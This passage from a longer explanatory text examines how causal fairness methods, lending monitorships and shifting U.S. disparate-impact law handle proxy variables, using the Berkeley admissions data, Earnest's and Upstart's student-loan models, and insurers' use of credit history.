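and they add up to the whole gap. To estimate the middle term, the analyst applies the men's admission rate in each department to the women's applications. For the six departments this gives 30.3%, the same as the women's actual rate. The direct effect is zero, and the whole gap runs through department choice.

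The calculation can also start from the other end, by applying the women's admission rates to the men's applications. That gives 51.5%, well above the men's actual 44.5%, mainly because Department A admitted women at a much higher rate and received so many of the men's applications. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two versions, so that nobody has to pick a starting point:

| Percentage points in favour of men | Direct | Through department choice | Total |
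|---|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates, women's applications | 0.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Women's admission rates, men's applications | −7.0 | 21.2 | 14.2 |
| Average | −3.5 | 17.7 | 14.2 |

All three rows support the conclusion that the committees did not disadvantage women and that department choice accounts for at least the whole gap.

This reading depends on an assumption that Bickel and colleagues stated, that the men and women applying in a given discipline were equally well qualified. Suppose that 92.5% of the women who applied to Department A had outstanding records and only 30% of the men did. Suppose also that the committee admitted 90% of the outstanding men but 85% of the outstanding women, and 50% of the other men but 45% of the other women. It would be discriminating against women at both levels, yet its admission rates would be exactly those in the table, 62% for men and 82%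 for women. These shares are invented and rather extreme, but the table doesn't record applicants' qualifications, so it cannot rule them out. In the diagram, ability would be another cause of both department choice and admission, and someone who knows the departments has to judge whether to include it.

### Opposite verdicts on the same figures

Two analysts who accept the diagram and all the numbers above can still disagree about whether the university discriminated, because the causal methods require them to first classify department choice as a legitimate reason or a proxy.

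Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, provide two labels for this. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some route of arrows leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy variable, in their narrower use of the word, is one that the attribute influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the decision. A model's score R shows no proxy discrimination through P if

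P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for every pair of values p and p′. The "do" means that someone sets P from outside, as in an experiment, and does not merely observe it.

Neither analyst makes an arithmetic error, but they label department choice differently. The first marks it as resolving, so the route through it is acceptable, only the direct effect matters, and women have no complaint against the committees. The second marks it as a proxy. Moving an applicant from Department F to Department A raises the chance of admission from 6% to 62% at the men's rates, so under that label the equation fails badly and the admissions process discriminates.

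If no one labels department choice as a legitimate reason or a proxy, the verdict on Berkeley depends on the default assumption. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every causal path from the protected attribute is suspect until someone justifies it, so Berkeley's admissions count as discriminatory. They do not under the benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. Choosing between these viewpoints is like choosing who bears the burden of proof in a trial.

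Calling a feature a proxy also affects how a developer builds a model. Suppose a model computes a score R = λ₁P + λ₂X, where P is the proxy and X is another feature that P affects with strength β. Setting P to p contributes a total of (λ₁ + λ₂β)p to the score. To remove this contribution, the developer sets λ₁ = −λ₂β. For example, if referees rate applicants with women's names 2 points lower and the model multiplies ratings by 3, the model must add 6 points for a woman's name. Deleting the name would leave the referees' bias in the score, so the developer has to use the proxy to cancel that bias.

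Plečko and Bareinboim put the same decision into legal language. Their procedure takes three inputs: the data, a simplified diagram, and a business-necessity set, which lists the variables that may justify a disparity. The simplified diagram sorts everything except the protected attribute and the outcome into mediators and confounders, which correlate with the attribute without being its effects, as age may. The procedure then runs as follows:

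1. Test whether the direct effect is zero. If it is not, there is evidence of disparate treatment.
2. If the mediators are outside the business-necessity set, test whether the indirect effect is zero. If it is not, there is evidence of disparate impact.
3. If the confounders are outside the set, do the same for the part of the gap that runs through them.

An analyst who puts department choice in the set skips the second step, while one who leaves it out finds an indirect effect of 14 to 21 points and reports disparate impact. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, male US government employees earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. A data scientist attributes about $10,000 to a direct effect and about $5,100 to education, family and type of work. The data scientist also "decides" that differences linked to age, race and nationality are not discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim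 give no reason in the example for this decision, which removes one of the tests.

The classification also determines which effects a trained model should reproduce. According to *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), an effect outside the business-necessity set should be zero in the model's predictions, while an effect inside it should be as large as in the real outcomes. With the men's admission rates as the starting point, a model of Berkeley admissions should therefore reproduce a gap of 14.2 points if the effect is ruled inside the set, and no gap if it is ruled outside.

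*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds an intermediate option, weak business necessity, which matters when a developer turns a score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a bank's model gives everyone in one group a 52% chance of repaying and everyone in another group 48%. If the bank lends to anyone above 50%, a 4-point gap in predicted repayment becomes a 100-point gap in lending. Strong business necessity permits the whole disparity along a route, while weak business necessity permits the disparity in the underlying outcome but not the part that the cut-off adds. An adjudicator who accepts a feature must therefore also say how much disparity it justifies.

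### A stricter test and the model it needs

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed, starts from an individual. A decision is fair to a woman if it would have been the same had she been a man. With Ŷ for the prediction or decision, X for the person's other recorded features and U for unrecorded background factors, the condition is

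P(Ŷ_{S←s}(U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′}(U) = y | X = x, S = s).

To check for counterfactual fairness, an analyst infers the likely background factors from what is known about the person, changes S in the equations, and recalculates everything that S affects. In one version of the simplified Berkeley model, committees ignore sex, arts departments admit 10% of applicants and science departments admit 80%. Half of the women but only 30% of the men apply to the arts, so two in five women who apply to the arts would have applied to the sciences if they were men. A woman who applies to the arts has a 10% chance of admission, but as a man she would have had a chance of 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%. The process is counterfactually unfair to her, even though the committee ignored her sex.

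Department choice is thus suspect under counterfactual fairness unless the analyst exempts it, which Kusner and colleagues allow in path-specific versions. Without an exemption, the simplest way to satisfy the condition is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, and there may be none. When Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, they judged that race and sex had affected both the entrance test and earlier grades. They therefore assumed an unrecorded quantity called "knowledge" that race and sex did not affect, and estimated it from the scores. The average prediction error was 0.929 using this estimate, up from 0.873 using all the features.

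The result of that experiment depended mostly on the assumption about knowledge, which the data could not confirm. Kusner and colleagues say that such assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. They recommend treating the model as provisional, which is reasonable in research, but a rejected applicant may want to know who chose the equations.

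### Exempt variables and similar people

Methods that rely less on diagrams also require human judgment. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search a model for weighted combinations of inputs that both correlate closely with a protected attribute and strongly influence the result. A person has to set the thresholds for "closely" and "strongly", and can also exempt an input because the business needs it, which the search then takes into account. An exempt variable plays much the same role as a resolving variable. The method can find combinations that no developer would have thought to examine, but someone still has to decide which inputs deserve an exemption.

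Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, begin from the idea that a fair system treats similar people similarly. The formal condition is that for any two people i and j,

|P(Y = 1 | i) − P(Y = 1 | j)| ≤ d(i, j),

where d is a metric that measures how different the two people are for the task in question. Consider two Berkeley applicants with equally good records, one applying to Department A and the other to Department F. If they have the average chances for men, their chances differ by 56 points. The university satisfies the condition only if the metric places them at least 0.56 apart, which means treating department choice as a real difference between them. If the metric ignores departments, the university fails.

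Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil-rights organisation might propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. This would take the decision away from the developer, who has an interest in the result. But the regulator would have to compare every possible pair of applicants, which is far more work than ruling on a single feature.

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that a public metric can't replace a causal diagram. They describe a hypothetical company that gives men extra points for being men, while an unrecorded factor linked to sex cancels the advantage in the data. Under a metric that compares only aptitude scores, this company passes and a second company, which ignores sex, fails. An adjudicator who sets a metric without asking how the data arose could therefore punish the wrong company.

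| Method | What a person must supply | What this means at Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving and proxy variables | A diagram, a label for each contested variable and a default for the rest | Is department choice resolving, a proxy or neither? |
| Path-specific effects | A diagram and a judgement on every route | Does it matter why women chose those departments? |
| Business-necessity set | A simplified diagram and the permitted variables | May department choice justify a gap? |
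| Counterfactual fairness | A causal model, including unrecorded factors | Where would this woman have applied as a man? |
| Exempt variables | Two thresholds and a list of exemptions | Is department choice exempt? |
| Similarity metric | A distance between any two people | Are equally good applicants to A and F alike? |

Path-specific effects are hard to judge because applicants can choose the same department for different reasons. A woman might have applied to English because she preferred it, because her school had taught her little mathematics, or because engineers had discouraged her. Someone could accept the first reason and reject the other two. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path, but call this "tedious in practice". At Berkeley it was impossible, because the admissions data recorded which departments applicants chose but not why.

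### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

All of the causal calculations assume that it makes sense to change a person's sex in a model while leaving other things as they were. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can alter one arrow without changing what the rest of the diagram means. For sex, this requires a trait that exists separately from its social consequences and then produces them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed consequences are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made a similar argument about race.

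If this is right, the split between direct and indirect effects at Berkeley is less informative than it appears. The expectation that women would study literature and men would build machines was part of what being a woman meant in 1973. A university that gives few places to the subjects associated with women may be treating women worse even if the direct effect is zero. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask what the practice means socially, a question close to Hellman's test of whether using a feature demeans people.

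Causal researchers had already answered part of this. Kusner and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat a change of sex in a model as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application and measure how employers respond. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly prefer to intervene on names or other visible signs rather than the attribute itself.

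These replies work well against the older complaint that nobody can assign people a sex at random, but less well against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. An experiment with names can show whether a committee reacts to a woman's name, but it cannot show whether applying to English is an effect of being a woman or part of being one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) identifies the related difficulty that someone has to choose which imaginary worlds to compare and which of them count as close to ours. In the simplified model, a woman who applied to the arts would have a 10% chance of admission as a man if only the box on her form changed, and a 38% chance if her upbringing changed too.

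A more modest defence holds despite the objection. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal tools make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. The Berkeley table supports this. Applying each department's admission rate for men to the women's applications gives an overall rate of 30.3%, whether or not sex is a cause of anything. Someone who rejects the causal interpretation can still use that figure to show that the gap arises between departments and not within them.

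### How well the methods fit the law

In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Alice Xiang (2021) makes a legal case for causal methods. Many technical remedies for bias need data on race or sex, while American courts strongly prefer decisions that ignore both. Kusner and colleagues give an example of the conflict. Suppose that aggressive drivers like red cars, and that drivers of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges drivers of that race. Adding race to a linear model corrects the error, but the fairer model then openly uses the protected attribute. Xiang argues that causation could reconcile the technical and legal approaches, because discrimination law is already concerned with what caused a decision or a disparity.

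Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure only partly matches American disparate-impact law. They note that plaintiffs often have to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity, but that connection concerns the effects of an employer's rule, which a court can examine without deciding whether sex causes anything. The procedure also has no equivalent of the last step in a disparate-impact case, the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Once department choice is in the business-necessity set, the procedure doesn't analyze that route any further. A court could still consider whether the university might have met the same need with a smaller gap, for example by moving places to crowded departments.

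### Who draws the diagram

Most causal researchers expect several people to contribute to the diagram. Plečko and Bareinboim want domain experts, social scientists and policymakers to take part. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes the work on resolving variables, refers to "deliberate judgment calls" and leaves the labelling to modellers and stakeholders. *Fair Enough?* (2023) recommends discussing the variables and their roles before anyone calculates a fairness measure. This is good advice, but it does not settle whose label prevails if the economist calls department choice resolving and the applicants call it a proxy. Dwork and colleagues' regulator would at least have the authority to decide.

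At Berkeley, the university's own staff made the judgement. Bickel was a professor of statistics, O'Connell worked in data processing for the Graduate Division, and Hammel, who started the investigation, was one of the division's associate deans. They could obtain records that would have been hard for an outsider to get, and they published enough for others to check their reasoning. They also had a stake in the result, and warned in a note that federal agencies relying on the overall figures would have felt justified in withholding substantial research funding. Their finding was not binding, and they said that it did not deal with "politically or morally defined null hypotheses".

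Without evidence about applicants' qualifications, the department figures would have given a federal agency little ground for punishing the admissions committees. The agency would still have had to decide what the university owed women who applied to crowded fields. In the simplified model, the indirect effect is λβ, so it is zero if either λ or β is zero. Schools and families strongly influence λ, although Bickel and colleagues thought a university could press schools to prepare girls and boys equally. The university has more control over β because it can fund more places in departments that reject most applicants.

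## School default rates in student-loan models

At Berkeley, researchers examined decisions that admissions committees had already made by hand. In consumer lending, the developer makes the first decision by choosing what goes into a model, and others review that choice later, if at all. Two American companies, Earnest and Upstart, scored borrowers partly by the college they attended. A state attorney general reviewed Earnest's choice, and an outside law firm reviewed Upstart's.

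### Earnest's scorecard

The U.S. Department of Education publishes a Cohort Default Rate for each college. The rate is the share of former students who begin repaying federal loans in a given fiscal year and default by the end of the second fiscal year after that. The department can exclude colleges with very high rates from federal loan programmes, so the rate began as a test of colleges rather than of borrowers.

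Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the company's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes its first refinancing model as a scorecard. Staff, rather than an algorithm, chose the variables and weights that they expected to predict default. One variable was the default rate of the applicant's college, which produced a subscore that counted toward the total. Applicants with higher totals got better interest rates.

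Earnest stopped using the variable on 13 September 2017. Almost eight years later, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) still listed ending use of the variable among the changes Earnest would make.

The attorney general alleged that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and loan terms. The office gave no figures. It alleged that each use broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against credit discrimination, and therefore the state's consumer protection law. Separately, it called the use unfair and deceptive under state law.

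The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and had no firm procedure for finding out whether the variables its staff picked would predict default. According to the office, Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. That design could carry a preference that staff had chosen by hand into the later model.

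Rejected applicants had little chance to object. Staff picked the reasons for each refusal from a drop-down menu, and some versions left out education variables. If the real reason was missing, staff chose another one. An applicant whose college had lowered their score in the model could therefore receive a letter that gave a different reason.

Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of law, but agreed to pay $2.5 million. Nobody ruled on business necessity, the second step of the disparate-impact test, so the case sets no precedent on whether a college's default rate is a proxy for race. The settlement bars Earnest from using either the default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model.

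The settlement left the decision about every other variable to Earnest. The lender must set up an internal oversight team, test its models every year, keep an inventory of them and let employees report concerns about bias. It must also send the attorney general an initial compliance report and then annual reports for three years. But the settlement doesn't specify a statistical test or an acceptable level of disparity. If Earnest replaced the default rate with, say, the average income of a college's graduates, its own team would be the first to decide whether that was a proxy.

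### For and against using a school's record

A lender has some reason to consider where a borrower studied, because a college's default rate may reflect job prospects that do not yet appear in a recent graduate's income or credit file. Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart, cites 2017 federal estimates that 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had a history too limited or too old to produce a score. Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely to be in these groups. If education data allow a lender to approve some people without scores, removing the data could hurt people the removal was meant to protect.

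The objection is that a borrower who has never missed a payment can lose points because other students from the same school defaulted. The school's rate includes students who left without a degree, while many people who refinance have graduated and found work. Family wealth also affects whether former students default, so a college that admits many students from poor families can have a high rate even if it teaches them well. Because wealth differs by race, the penalty also differs by race.

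An analyst could partly test whether a school's default rate is a proxy for race by checking whether it still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race with similar incomes, debts and credit records. Neither Earnest nor the attorney general published such a test, and it would not settle whether lenders should count classmates' defaults against a borrower.

### Upstart's changes and the outside monitor

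Upstart runs a lending platform for banks. Its model predicts whether applicants will default or repay early, and software turns those predictions into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, the applicant gets no loan.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lending of this kind charged applicants from minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed the finding, then negotiated an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a racial-justice organisation. The agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) named Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor to test whether the model disadvantaged any protected group and whether there were less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain" its predictiveness. The parties later disagreed about how much accuracy that required.

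Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admissions test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) also describes an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority racial group, of which Upstart counted more than 400. If graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, the model treats a college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the second group whose graduates earn $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average.

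With this adjustment, Upstart decided that income differences within each group of colleges can affect the score but differences between the two groups cannot. This resembles accepting one route from sex to admission at Berkeley and rejecting another, but Upstart set the threshold at 80%, and a college just below that gets no adjustment. Relman Colfax tested the model only after these changes and did not measure their effect.

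The monitor then looked for proxies. It defined a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its correlation with a protected attribute, which falls between the strict and broad statistical definitions. To begin, it trained simple models to guess applicants' race from all of Upstart's inputs and compared them with random guesses that followed each group's share of borrowers. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) repeated this for sex and age. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how many members of a group a model finds with how often its guesses are right:

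| Trait | Random guessing | Best model using Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

Relman Colfax considered the first two gains too small to matter, and no single input stood out as a predictor of race or sex. Inputs such as the year of graduation did predict age well, so the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers. Removing those inputs still made a statistically significant difference in at least one group, so the monitor concluded that they did more than indicate age and were probably not close proxies for it.

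These tests are more thorough than anything the attorney general described at Earnest, but they have gaps. Upstart had no record of applicants' race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, which makes any link between race and the inputs harder to detect. Relman Colfax also decided for itself how large a gain would be worrying. Most importantly, the model can combine inputs into new features that the tests could not examine, so the monitor said it could not rule out proxies.

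### How a search for a fairer model works

A model can have a disparate impact without containing a close proxy. To measure disparate impact, the monitor, Relman Colfax, divided the approval rate of a protected group by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, for example, the ratio is 0.85. Relman Colfax searched for alternatives whenever the gap was statistically significant and the ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the 0.80 rule of thumb in employment law. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022, although the exact figures were withheld from the public reports. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity.

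Alternatives exist because many models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. The inputs to a credit model overlap heavily. When Relman Colfax condensed Upstart's inputs into separate components, it could drop about 54% of them and still keep more than 95% of the variation in the data. One measure of payment history can therefore be removed from a model when another provides nearly the same information.

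Two models can have the same total error but be wrong about different people. Suppose each wrongly rejects 100 applicants who would have repaid. If 40 of the 100 are Black under one model and 25 under the other, the models are equally accurate, but the first wrongly rejects 15 more Black applicants. Ordinary training selects only for low error, so it doesn't favor the second model.

The monitor's search ran as follows:

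1. Select some of Upstart's existing inputs and leave out the rest.
2. Adjust the settings that control training, and train a new model.
3. Measure the new model's error and its approval ratios.
4. Repeat with many other combinations, using the results to steer towards smaller disparities.
5. Run the promising models through Upstart's own pricing software to see who would get a loan.

This search uses race, but the finished model does not receive it as an input. Relman Colfax also limited what it would recommend. For example, an alternative could not push another group's ratio below 0.90 or make predictions for that group meaningfully less accurate. Small changes were acceptable. In one of the monitor's hypothetical cases, an alternative could still pass if it raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

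Most of the models that the search produced were too inaccurate or did not improve the ratios. Relman Colfax concentrated on two, which it compared with the model that Upstart was then using:

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
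| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

The profit estimates wrongly assume that Upstart's existing model was exactly right about every borrower. In a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. The data also couldn't show how applicants Upstart rejected would have repaid.

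Upstart earns a fee on each loan that an applicant accepts, so either alternative would raise its direct revenue. But the banks and investors would bear the lower profit, and they might take their money elsewhere. Borrowers could also suffer if they received loans they could not repay. Relman Colfax tested for this and found that Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer reliable borrowers.

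### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4, because it allowed error to increase by up to 10 points. It got this figure by dividing the data into five parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the other four. The average error across the five tests had a standard error of 10 points, so there was about a 68% chance that another such average would fall within 10 points of the first. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it launched the model, so it could hardly reject another model for performing within the same range.

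Upstart compares the two models directly on the same test data. Some invented error scores show why the methods can disagree:

| Part used for testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 972 | 986 | 1,000 | 1,014 | 1,028 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 975 | 990 | 1,005 | 1,020 | 1,035 | 1,005 |
| Difference | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The existing model's errors have a standard deviation of 22.1, so the standard error of their average is 22.1/√5, or about 10. The alternative is only 5 points worse, so it passes the monitor's test. But the differences between the two models' errors hardly vary, and their standard error is 1.6/√5, or about 0.7. A difference of 5 is seven times that, so Upstart's method would show that the alternative is less accurate.

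Upstart's method is better for detecting whether one model is less accurate than another, since in this example the alternative is worse on every part. But a reliable difference can be too small to matter, as Relman Colfax pointed out. The monitor's limit is also flawed because it depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. With Upstart's 15 tests, the permitted loss would fall from 10 points to about 5, even though the business had not changed. The monitor thought 5 was probably too narrow because the repeated tests reuse the same data. Model 2 passed under either limit. A limit on lost profit would address the business question more directly, but the monitor treated its profit estimates as secondary because they assumed that the existing model was right.

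One experiment supported the monitor. It compared a simplified version of the model with a fairer alternative, both trained on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from that period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Relman Colfax had used data up to early 2021, including the test loans, to decide which inputs to remove.

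The law didn't settle the matter. Under the official commentary on federal credit rules, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", and others have used looser wording. Relman Colfax knew of no case on models like these and accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. Some lenders set their own limit on lost accuracy, such as a 5% drop in a standard measure.

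Upstart did not adopt Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart accepted the 0.90 threshold, improved its testing before each update and adopted most of the other recommendations. It refused the rule on tolerated loss, claiming that the monitor's approach would reduce its model's accuracy too much, and offered its own method of finding alternatives. Upstart planned to use that method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and the monitor did not check its claimed benefits.

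Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model. This is because training has already optimized the existing model for accuracy. Elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing", the monitor wrote. The monitor had seen far more of the model than a plaintiff normally would, but the lender still decided how much accuracy it was willing to lose.

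Fagan's article on proxy discrimination after *Students for Fair Admissions*, the 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, proposes a test that courts could apply. A decision tool that uses proxies would be acceptable if it had the "weakest total proxy power" among the alternatives. If two algorithms predict repayment equally well and only one uses postal codes, the other would be the acceptable one. This works when the models are equally accurate, but Model 2 was slightly less accurate than Upstart's model. Fagan would have lawmakers develop caps for such cases over time, which leaves open who decides how much loss of accuracy to tolerate. The test also measures the strength of the proxies rather than who gets a loan, so a model with weaker proxies could still have a larger approval gap.

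### A test of what one input reveals

In November 2026 Sharma, an Upstart employee, proposed a way to measure proxies that does not depend on what the model predicts. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) takes the term "proxy capacity" from Weerts and colleagues, who use it to mean how far a protected attribute can be reconstructed from a feature. The paper carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's own and that it does not describe whether or how Upstart uses the methods. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

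Sharma argues that measures of average correlation overlook features that reveal a group only at certain values. In a standard census dataset, for example, one such measure linked the value "United States" for native country more closely to Asian and Pacific Islander people than it linked China, India or Vietnam. Sharma's test instead divides a feature X into ranges and looks for the one where members of the group Z are most concentrated. The feature is a proxy if

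max P(Z = 1 | X) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence the tester requires, measured as how many times more likely members of the group must be than other people to fall in that range. A fixed threshold would make proxies for small groups harder to detect. With B set at 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants but 37% for a group that makes up 3%.

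Whether a college's default rate counts as a proxy depends on B. Suppose that 12% of all applicants are Black, but 35% are Black among the tenth of applicants whose colleges have the highest default rates. Black applicants are then about 3.9 times as likely as others to fall in that tenth. The default rate is a proxy if B is 3, which sets the threshold at 29%, but not if B is 19, which sets it at 72%. Sharma uses both values as illustrations and leaves the choice to the organisation doing the testing. That organisation could take guidance from features such as credit scores, which differ by race but which lenders already accept. This benchmark would be convenient for a lender, but it assumes that the industry was right to accept those features.

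The paper also offers an alternative to deleting a proxy. A second program uses the applicant's other data to alter the feature so that it reveals less about group membership. One test used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with level of education as the feature. Removing it lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.887. At three of the settings that Sharma reports for one type of altering program, changing the feature instead of removing it avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss.

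This could be useful when a feature contains both kinds of information, as a school's record may. But the test examines one input at a time, and several inputs that pass separately can still reveal race when combined. Sharma acknowledges this and relies on disparate-impact testing to deal with these combinations, but lenders now have less legal reason to do that testing.

### The retreat from disparate impact in federal credit law

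In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, the doctrine pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results by race to avoid being sued. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then changed Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has not recognised disparate impact.

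The Bureau based the change mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing law. When the Bureau proposed the change in November 2025, it said that lenders would still be liable for using neutral criteria as proxies if they intended to favour or disadvantage a group. That is close to the intentional definition of a proxy, which learned models rarely meet.

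Consumer and civil-rights groups opposed the change, citing congressional reports on the Act from 1976 that endorsed an effects test modelled on *Griggs*. The Bureau had also said for years in its commentary that Congress intended such a test. A practical objection is that a lender that looks only for intentional proxies has no reason to look for disparities in approvals or for models that would reduce them. At Upstart, Relman Colfax found no evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race, but it did find a disparity in approvals and a model that would have reduced it.

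A borrower can still ask a court to read the Act differently, since the Bureau changed its regulation and not the statute. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law. But the Act protects lenders that follow the Bureau's official rules in good faith, even if a court later rejects those rules, so borrowers have less reason to sue.

In 2015, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. Relman Colfax notes that the Act covers home-improvement and home-equity loans as well as mortgages. It therefore applies to some lending by companies like Upstart, but not to student-loan refinancing.

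For student loans, state law now matters more. The Massachusetts attorney general's first argument against Earnest, that breaking the federal credit law also broke state law, would be harder to make about a loan decision today. The argument that using the default rate was itself unfair and deceptive does not depend on Regulation B. The executive order also directed the U.S. attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so those rules may be challenged too. Earnest's promise not to use college default rates or rankings remains in force unless a court or a written agreement between both parties changes it.

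## Credit history and other outside data in insurance

Earnest and Upstart chose their own variables and answered for them afterwards, but in insurance, American regulators and legislatures often rule on a whole category of data for every company in a state. Credit history, one of the most disputed categories, helps predict how much a person will claim on a car policy, but it also differs by race. The insurance regulator of Washington, D.C., DISB, cites a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study in which Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among those with low credit-based insurance scores. DISB wrote that whether it would let insurers use such factors to explain a gap in premiums was "a separate question".

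### The actuarial standard

American insurance law has long prohibited "unfair discrimination" in prices, which in this context means charging different prices to people with the same expected cost. Under this actuarial standard, a factor is fair if it predicts cost. Suppose that drivers with good credit cost an insurer $600 a year on average, drivers with poor credit cost $900, and the two groups are the same size. Charging each group its own average cost is fair by this standard, while charging everyone $750 makes drivers with good credit subsidise those with poor credit.

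Competition also discourages an insurer from being the only one to give up a predictive factor. If one company charges everyone $750, a rival that checks credit can offer $650 to the drivers who cost less to insure. Those drivers leave, and the first company is left with customers who cost $900 and pay $750. A rule that binds every insurer in the state removes this problem.

The actuarial standard rules out price optimization, the practice of varying premiums by how much each customer seems willing to pay, whatever their risk. The Consumer Federation of America called for bans on this practice in *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization*. Such a ban enforces the standard, whereas a ban on using credit history overrides it, because credit history does predict claims.

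### Colorado's departure from the standard

Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) urged Colorado to act against insurers' use of "highly questionable" data on credit history, education and occupation. The legislature passed the bill that year. As codified in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), the law concerns data that insurers use to supplement their traditional methods. Using such data, or a model that contains them, is unfair discrimination if three conditions hold:

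1. The data correlate with race, sex or another protected attribute.
2. Their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

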